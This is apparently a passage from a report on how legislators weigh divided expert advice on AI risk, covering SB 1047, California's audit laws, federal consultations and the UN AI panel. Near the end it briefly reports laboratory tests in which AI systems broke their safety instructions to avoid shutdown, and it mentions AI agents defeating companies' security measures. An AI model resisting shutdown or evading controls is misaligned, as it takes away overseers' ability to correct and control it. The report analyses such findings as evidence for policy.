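*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. To match experts to the risks they knew about, the study had participants choose which risks they had expertise in and rate only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one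 another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks remained above 10%. These figures can't be compared with the extinction forecasts in earlier sections, because a financial loss with no deaths can count as a catastrophe.

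Saeri and colleagues distinguish three disagreements. The first is about vulnerability, or who is exposed to a risk and how badly it could hurt them. They consider this largely factual, since better evidence could in principle settle it. The second is about who is responsible for dealing with a risk, which they consider largely normative. For example, people can disagree about whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by several AI systems interacting, because they disagree about how much blame belongs to a distant cause. The third is about severity. The experts' typical estimates were similar, but the probabilities they gave to a catastrophe differed sharply.

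Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how far it causes the harm. Ability and causation are at least partly factual. Two experts might rate a computing company differently because one thinks it can detect misuse of its machines and the other doesn't. The survey asked for a single rating of responsibility, so it can't show how much of the disagreement was about values. An adviser who asked experts about obligation, ability and causation separately would know when to look for more evidence and when to leave the choice to legislators.

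Letting people rate only what they know is a sensible answer to complaints about credentials, but it can bias the results. As the researchers acknowledge, specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. To qualify, participants generally needed at least two years in a relevant role or three contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Someone who looked into these risks, decided they were small and moved on to other work would probably not be in the sample. In Field's survey, by contrast, most respondents were academics working on AI, and 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Legislators who hear what "AI experts" think should therefore ask what kind of experts were surveyed.

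### Technical staff inside government

Governments can hire their own technical experts instead of relying on outside ones. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for more technical staff in governance bodies and more research on the tools that regulators need. They compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what was technically possible at the time, and found that some rules depended on tools that didn't exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, but no tests existed for many risks. Developers also have to notify the authorities when they use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, but the authorities had no way to check whether a company was training such a model. A lawyer drafting these rules might not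 notice either problem.

Reuel and colleagues want technical staff to help set priorities, turn them into precise requirements, and enforce those requirements. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software, so the regulator wrongly classed it as low-risk and it escaped closer scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues note that limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The case is a good argument for expertise, but it also shows that employing engineers is not enough if they don't understand the particular system. An AI regulator could hire excellent researchers and repeat the mistake if they had too little time or too little access to the models.

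Governments have gone furthest with testing. In September 2023, a British government task force said it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". By mid-2024, the United States, Japan and Canada had announced similar institutes. By late 2026, Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, was testing companies' models, and New York had its own centre at Binghamton University. Rules came more slowly in the United States. By February 2025, the country had fully adopted only one of the regulatory aims on Casper and colleagues' list, which was to have an AI institute. Governments also struggle to recruit experts because companies pay much more. According to 2017 figures that Reuel and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government.

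Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, objected to the British approach to AI safety shortly before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they accept that the government needs technical expertise but fear that hiring only technical experts reduces safety to an engineering problem. They point out that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and blame this for higher death rates among women in crashes. Similarly, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on darker skin and missed dangerously low levels in some patients during the Covid pandemic.

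These examples support including a broader range of expertise, but the missing knowledge was technical. A specialist in injuries to women's bodies, or a trial of the oximeter on patients with different skin tones, would have exposed the faults. Vallor and Luger also ask who decides which harms are significant and whose values an AI system should follow. More tests can't answer those questions. A philosopher on the staff can't answer them on the public's behalf either, but might notice when a tester has answered them without meaning to.

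Reuel and colleagues would probably agree with much of this. They reject the idea that technology alone can fix AI's harms, and they want researchers to work with lawyers and social scientists. The practical disagreement is about whom to hire first. A team that has to test a model next month needs people who can run the test, and the task force's report suggests it also needs someone to ask whether the team is studying the right problem.

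Mittelsteadt suggests training some existing government staff. In 2023, the US State Department was testing postings in which diplomats study one important technology for several years, with credit on their employment records and possibly better chances of promotion. That is long enough to acquire some interactional expertise, which an adviser can't acquire in the month before a vote.

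## Divided experts before lawmakers: California's SB 1047 and US federal consultations

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry). Technologists argued fiercely over whether it would save lives or crush progress in AI (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the vote and asked a group of experts for advice. In 2025 he signed a milder law, and in late 2026 a second panel recommended several measures much like those he had vetoed.

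### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision.

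Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have banned release if the risk of such harm was "unreasonable", and required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

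The drafters had anticipated some technical objections. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. They also planned a nine-member board to approve updates to the computing threshold. It would have had separate seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, two for AI academics, and one each for the AI industry and the open-source community. This mix was sensible, since no single specialty covers the question. But no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have come from a company that trained such models.

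### Technical, legal and economic claims

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release after the veto that experts thought catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Police and intelligence agencies should check the claim about what people are already trying to do, but how much models will help them, and how soon, are technical questions.

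OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley resisted the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and Brice describes an intense industry lobbying campaign. The claim that the bill would crush innovation is mainly economic, because it depends on what the audits and tests would cost and on whether companies would move, delay their models or pay.

How much the bill would burden developers was also a legal question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly told companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the protocol requirement but leaves out the ban on unreasonable risk. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of others building similar models. A lawyer who knows how courts treat other dangerous products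 is better placed than an AI researcher to predict how strict a court would be.

For open models, the legal and technical questions were harder to separate. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not forbid publishing the weights. But when testing the model, the developer had to consider what other people might do by modifying it. This raised a technical question about how much a stranger could change the model with a small budget, and a legal question about whether the original developer should be responsible for the result.

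### What a legislator could have known

A legislator who could not judge the technical claims could still have used Goldman's five kinds of evidence. One of these is the arguments experts offer. In the RAND experiment, language models had given no clear help in planning a biological attack, and Kapoor and colleagues had shown that few studies made any comparison with existing tools. Supporters of the bill could reasonably reply that RAND had tested models from 2023, while the Legislature's findings concerned what "future development" might make possible. But the argument would then depend on a forecast that nobody could check before the vote.

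Staff briefings were only partly helpful. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the March draft for a hearing in April, so a legislator who relied on it in August had to check each point against the final text.

Counting the experts on each side would have been misleading, because a position on the bill combines several judgements. Let H again be the claim that models will give attackers real help. Suppose that an expert has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and 20% if it is false. Suppose also that half of those who believe H oppose the bill anyway, on legal or economic grounds, and that everyone who rejects H opposes it. (All of these figures are invented.) The chance that an expert opposes the bill is then

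1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if H is true, and

1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if H is false.

A legislator who starts out 50% confident in H should drop only to 40% on hearing that an expert opposes the bill, but to 20% if the expert says that H is false. Support for the bill is stronger evidence than opposition in this example, because only experts who believe H support it, so hearing of an expert's support should move the legislator to 80%. Support would be weaker evidence if some experts backed the bill for other reasons, such as a general wish to restrain large companies. The legislator should therefore have asked each expert which part of the case they accepted and which they rejected.

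The legislator could have used credentials to decide whom to ask about each part, such as a machine-learning researcher about modified models and a lawyer about liability. Interests were easy to identify. OpenAI would have had to comply with the rules, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund exists to campaign for them. The state was not neutral either, since by Newsom's count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

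In August 2024, the experts' track records were too short to help legislators judge who was right about the models. Anthropic's prediction that serious biological risks might arrive in two or three years was only a year old, and the first large set of results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not come until 2025. Legislators could much more easily find out who stood to gain from the bill.

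### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone. He had two objections to the bill's design and one to its basis.

Newsom thought the bill covered too little because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous, and the public might feel falsely secure. The bill's text partly supports him. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so a dangerous new model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law. However, this is a reason to extend the rules to smaller models, or to base them on what a model can do. It would justify having no rules only if the false sense of security did more harm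 than the rules prevented, and Newsom offered no evidence of that.

He also thought the bill covered too much, because it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The setting is a good guide to some harms, such as an unfair loan decision, but not to the misuse that Wiener had in mind, since the same model might draft letters for one customer and help another break into a power company.

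Newsom's remaining objection was that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he pointed to the risk analyses that federal and state experts were already doing. This raises the evidence dilemma, because the bill would have required developers to run tests and keep records that others could check. Newsom had good grounds for calling the evidence thin in 2024, but the veto removed one way of getting more.

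### A report that took no side

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to lead a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published on 17 June 2025. Its 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who objects to basing policy on extinction probabilities. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse the report, but sceptics at least had a chance to object before publication.

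The group wrote that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks." It did not decide who had been right about SB 1047, and it declined to argue for or against any bill. It recommended measures that don't depend on settling the disagreement: publishing information about safety practices and testing, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and collecting reports of harm after release.

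Newsom had asked for empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues explained that the science of testing AI was too immature for policy to rely on trials like those used in medicine. They therefore counted simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries as evidence, and recommended policies that would generate more evidence. Their position on thresholds such as computing cost was closer to SB 1047 than Newsom's veto message was. They called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised the state to keep them adjustable.

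The group avoided one danger Pielke describes, that of presenting a preference for strict or loose rules as a scientific finding. But it accepted another by offering a single package built around transparency, where an honest broker would have set out several options, including stricter ones, with their likely consequences. A legislator would have learned little from the package about what a ban on unreasonable risk would achieve.

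Newsom signed SB 53 later in 2025. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the law built on the group's recommendations. Legislators could vote for SB 53 without deciding how dangerous the models were, as long as they thought the danger plausible enough to justify these requirements. But developers still choose most of what goes into their frameworks, so someone has to be able to judge whether a framework is good.

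### Auditors and a second panel

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for organisations that can show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

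Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some incentive to get one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry couldn't be left to grade its own homework, but a company can still decline an audit and assess itself.

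State officials will face one of Goldman's problems under the laws, because they will have to decide which auditors have real expertise. It is also hard to guarantee auditors' independence by rule. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

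On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to speed up both laws and to work with a new group of experts on stronger ones. He cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the four members: Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and had reviewed the first report; Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former technology executive. They released their recommendations in November, and the table compares three of them with SB 1047 and state law at the time.

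| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | State law in autumn 2026 | Second panel's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required every year | Voluntary | Required |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required | Developer must show it can, and the state can order it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |

CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* also notes that the shutdown proposal revives an idea from the vetoed bill. New evidence partly explains this. Agents that defeat security measures bear directly on whether developers can control their systems. The attempts to make weapons are weaker evidence, since an attempt doesn't show that the model helped. Politics probably mattered too, since CalMatters reports that many people expect Newsom to run for president.

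The second panel had less than eight weeks, compared with about nine months for the first. None of its four members was among the machine-learning researchers who had helped write the first report, although whether a shutdown would work is largely a technical question. One proposal would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI because, according to CalMatters, some experts believe this practice makes systems more dangerous. The first group had tried not to depend on disputed claims of this kind.

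### Who gives evidence to federal agencies

US federal agencies usually consult more openly. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also ask for information before they have a proposal. Some researchers fear that companies can dominate this process by supplying more technical material than anyone else.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this by counting what commenters cited. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI that had each led to a government response. They then dropped attachments shorter than two pages, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. (The appendix gives 26 consultations for the same 2,664 comments, perhaps because the filters removed every comment from the other 14.) Most of the short comments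 came from individuals, so the study describes organised commenters better than the public.

A language model then extracted the citations. To check it, the researchers marked 4,813 passages by hand in 101 comments. Depending on the part of the citation, 80% to 82% of what the model extracted was right, and it found 81% to 90% of what the researchers had marked. The researchers sorted most of the sources into types using simple rules, such as looking for a government web address. A second language model searched the web for the remaining 2,714, and the researchers kept the half it classified with confidence. They checked 623 of those by hand and found three errors. These error rates are acceptable for comparing large groups if the errors are spread evenly across those groups.

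The table shows how often each group cited each kind of source, compared with businesses writing comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research | Law | Government documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* | 1.6* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* | 3.4 |
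| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Comments of typical length had about four citations if they came from a business and nearly ten if they came from a university. According to the abstract, universities and government bodies also cited significantly more legal sources, but the detailed results support that only for civil society groups and trade associations. Trade associations often represent the same businesses, and a company can write a short letter with few sources and leave the legal argument to its association. Counting the two separately therefore understates what industry supplies.

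Preprints, papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between groups. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, and 43.5% of those cited had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

Tran and colleagues found that 38 of the 779 organisations they examined made about 55% of all self-citations. These included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations, although the researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves most often, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. Their discussion still suggests that businesses refer most often to their own research, but in their figures 40% of the research papers universities cited were their own, compared with about 16% for businesses. Businesses stood out because 64% of their self-cited papers were preprints, but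 that is only 75 citations.

### What the counts leave out

Counting citations gives a careful experiment and a press release equal weight. It also doesn't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, which 1a3orn checked in the paper on open models, finding the support lacking. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources. More than half of the sources were websites, a category that includes both news stories and companies' technical reports. A laboratory's test results on its own website may be the best evidence available on its model, but if the laboratory cited them, the study would count them as a website and a self-citation. An independent group that ran the only test of something would also have to cite itself.

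The counts are a poor guide to Pielke's roles for the same reason. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and treat the businesses' few citations as "clear evidence" of issue advocacy. But a campaign group could cite a statute, three papers and a newspaper to support one ban, while a business could set out four options and cite nothing. The researchers admit that their data do not record which options a comment supports, so the data do not fully support the labels.

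The researchers could not measure influence, because many of the consultations have not led to rules. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. Companies can also reach policymakers through lobbying, the press and testimony, where they don't have to cite sources.

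Even well-sourced evidence may reach lawmakers of only one party. Tran and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Furnas and co-authors examined research cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main parties. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the separation is partisan, because a paper cited by only one document can't be shared. Suppose 90% of papers had one citation and 10% had two, each side made half the citations, and party made no difference to who cited what. Half of the papers with two citations would then be cited by both sides, which is 5% of the total.

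The separation is a problem for legislators whatever its cause. Goldman's method of watching how experts answer one another works only if both sides discuss the same evidence. Republicans and Democrats who have read different papers may each think the other side has no answer. Before a hearing, committee staff could ask each side's witnesses to respond in writing to the main studies the other side cites.

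## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Witnesses at a hearing may have read different studies, so legislators would benefit from a body that has read all of them and can report where specialists agree. Two international groups now try to do this for AI. One published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a preliminary report that July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 to review climate research for governments.

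### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote California's 2025 report on AI, describes how the IPCC chooses and organises its authors in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Governments and other organisations nominate experts. A bureau of experts then chooses authors for their expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, so a glacier specialist doesn't have to judge the cost of a carbon tax. One group covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its effects and how to adapt to them, and the third covers how to limit it.

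The working groups don't vote. They meet repeatedly and argue until they agree on a statement or accept that they can't. If they can't, they describe the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary that ties each term to a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" might mean a chance of at least 66%, so that one reader doesn't take it to mean 55% and another 95%. They may also set out rival interpretations, and they attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers.

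Governments return at the end to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the most prominent part of each report. They edit it line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. This process gives them some control over the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later.

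The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions would cause, but governments choose what level to aim for. This is the National Research Council's distinction between risk assessment and risk management, with a different group responsible for each.

Bommasani admires the IPCC but reports the criticism that its search for consensus can leave out or play down extreme possibilities, because scientists agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. The criticism matters for AI because, as he points out, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

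### Forty members without government approval

Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the AI panel is to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial and professional interests. No country can have more than two members.

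The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that most of the panel's 40 members work in computer science or AI. The others include a philosopher, a physicist, a specialist in children's rights and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each employ a member. These members may know things about AI models that outsiders don't, but their employers have a stake in what the panel concludes.

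Only one biography mentions work as an economist, and none mentions biosecurity. Most members are therefore closer to Goldman's novice than to his expert on jobs or biological weapons, and have to decide which specialists to believe. They are better placed than a legislator to spot a badly designed study, and they can consult outsiders informally. But agreement among 40 AI experts is weaker evidence about a labour market than about a language model.

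The biggest departure from the IPCC's procedure is that the panel's findings don't need approval from the UN. This prevents governments from changing sentences they dislike, but it also means no government has committed itself to any of the findings. The United States objected to the panel from the start. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026).

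An earlier proposal would have given political representatives more influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. It also allowed notes of dissent. No single government could have blocked a sentence, but two-thirds of the council could still have weakened a true one. The notes of dissent would have required little effort, and a panel without an advisory council could publish them too.

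### Disagreement in the July report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. In a disclaimer, the members describe the text as "a broad consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point.

Ressa described it differently at the launch. According to a United Nations transcript, she said the members had written it in about a month and a half, and called it "the minimum we all agree on". She also said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". These descriptions conflict, because a minimum contains only what the least worried member accepts, while a centre is a compromise that members on both sides may dislike. The disclaimer suggests a compromise, but readers can't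 tell which points some members rejected or how many rejected them.

The panel shows disagreement best in its passage on economic growth, where it writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude" and lists four. Two concern total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, and two concern total output.

| Forecast | Effect, as the panel gives it | Rough yearly equivalent |
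|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Under 1% more productivity over ten years | Under 0.1% |
| Intermediate | 5–7% more output over ten years | 0.5–0.7% |
| Median in a large survey of experts | 1.2% a year by 2030 (United States) | 1.2% |
| Full automation | Output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply | No period given |

The passage also reports that most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts was between people who assumed the same rate of AI progress. Agreement on how fast AI will improve would therefore leave most of the economic dispute in place. The panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets will absorb AI, so studying how employers use AI would probably help a finance ministry more than another capability forecast.

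A tenfold rise is well over a hundred times as large as a 7% rise, so "an order of magnitude" describes the range only if the most extreme scenario is excluded. The main text presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote gives it simply as productivity growth. If the footnote is right, some of that growth would have happened without AI. Forty experts working quickly can miss this kind of discrepancy, just as hundreds of reviewers missed the bugs in the *AI 2027* simulation.

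### Disagreement smoothed over

The panel is less careful in its summary of where AI is heading. It writes that the field is advancing from today's reasoning models towards networks of AI agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Its long-term outlook includes "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel gives no date or probability for either statement and doesn't mention that experts dispute them. Elsewhere in the report, it attributes the idea that AI-written code will speed up progress to "some forecasters", and says that shortages of energy and high-quality data are holding progress back. Someone who reads only the summary would think experts had settled whether AI will accelerate its own development.

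In its discussion of jobs, the panel is too quick to explain why two studies disagree. One found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers. The other, from Denmark, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel calls the difference evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments. That may be true, but the American figure covers one young age group and the panel gives no age group for the Danish study, so the results could differ because the studies measured different people. The panel is more cautious in its list of evidence gaps, where it says that current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on jobs.

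The same list includes biological weapons. The panel writes, without a citation, that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for biological attacks. This claim is stronger than the experiments support, since the trial with 153 novices found some signs that language models help, but no clear effect on completing the core tasks. The panel is right to add that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

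### Recommendations by another name

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and later added that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The United Nations University (2025) similarly argues that keeping assessment separate from regulation preserves scientific credibility.

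The July report doesn't fully follow this rule. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that banning generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. It also says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are built. These may be good ideas, but each depends on a judgement about costs and values that the panel doesn't set out.

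Pielke's stealth issue advocate deliberately presents a preferred policy as science. There is no sign of that intent here, and a report about AI policy could hardly avoid discussing policy. But a statement that something is "needed" is less useful to a legislator than a comparison of options. On children and chatbots, an honest broker would have described a ban, age checks and liability for companies, with the likely effects of each, which would also have been closer to the mandate.

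### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the other report at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Governments could therefore advise the writers but lacked the power they have over the IPCC's summary. The contributors include Elizabeth Seger and Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on open models that 1a3orn criticised for its biology citations.

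Bommasani calls the 2025 edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. Its authors judged sources by their originality and impact, and by how openly they described their methods, limitations and opposing views. This let them include work that wasn't peer-reviewed, such as preprints and companies' own test results. But it also gave them more room to pick studies that suited them, so readers have to trust their judgement.

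The 2025 edition also shows that people who disagree about a risk can agree on how to measure it. According to Bommasani, it reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the danger of open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people could already do. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was. With this agreement, an adviser can look for a comparison group in any new study without first deciding whether open models are dangerous.

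The 2026 edition gives a range for the pace of AI progress by 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. According to the UN panel's July report, shortages of energy and data could slow progress, while AI that does AI research could speed it up. Past data can't rule out either outcome, as titotal's curves for METR's results showed. Even the steady trends that the UN panel cites leave a wide range. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years, and if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. A rule has to work at both ends of the range. A single forecast in the middle would hide that, though legislators might find it less frustrating.

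The two reports are not independent. The author list for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report includes five of the UN panel's 40 members, Bengio among them. It also includes Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition at least six times, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who repeat one another, an adviser who finds the same claim in both reports should check whether the second one cites anything new.

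### The quarrel over "apocalyptic" language

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A journalist asked panel members about such statements at an event in New York on 21 September, and The Straits Times reported their answers in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

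Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should invest in finding out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected that people had long talked about AI risk as if either everyone would die or it didn't matter. She said the truth was more nuanced and the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio said the problem with shouting is that somebody else can shout too. He wanted a rational global discussion that included both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

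None of the three said that the risk was small. Ressa had said in a press release for the July report from the United Nations (2026) that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high. Bengio had said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Their complaint in September was mainly about how people argue. Barral's employer could benefit if the public worried less about AI, so it matters that Bengio and Ressa, who don't share that interest and have both warned publicly about AI, made the same complaint.

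Bengio also distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. For example, the July report describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers can repeat those tests and check the results. It is an extrapolation to say that a future system would do the same outside the laboratory and succeed against people trying to stop it. The extrapolation may be reasonable, but it depends on further claims about what future systems will be able to do and how well people will defend themselves.

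Coxon's statement mixes these with a third kind of claim, about what developers believe. A survey could establish whether they believe that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Even if most of them do, that would be evidence about the danger only to the extent that they have reasons others lack. Warning loudly about an extrapolation isn't dishonest, but labeling it as one lets listeners ask what it is based on.

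### A conference as a source of consensus

Bommasani thinks both kinds of panel leave a gap. He divides the work into producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus, and argues that nobody in AI does the last properly. (He wrote before the UN panel existed, and doubted in a footnote whether it would survive American opposition.) He proposes that consensus be formed at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference from which Field recruited most of his survey respondents. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, which makes it more inclusive than any panel of 40, and its reputation might persuade policymakers to listen.

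He suggests three inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special category of papers could cover surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of conflicting results. The conference could also hold public debates on unsettled questions and survey researchers before and after, which would at least show whether argument changes their minds, as it hardly did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

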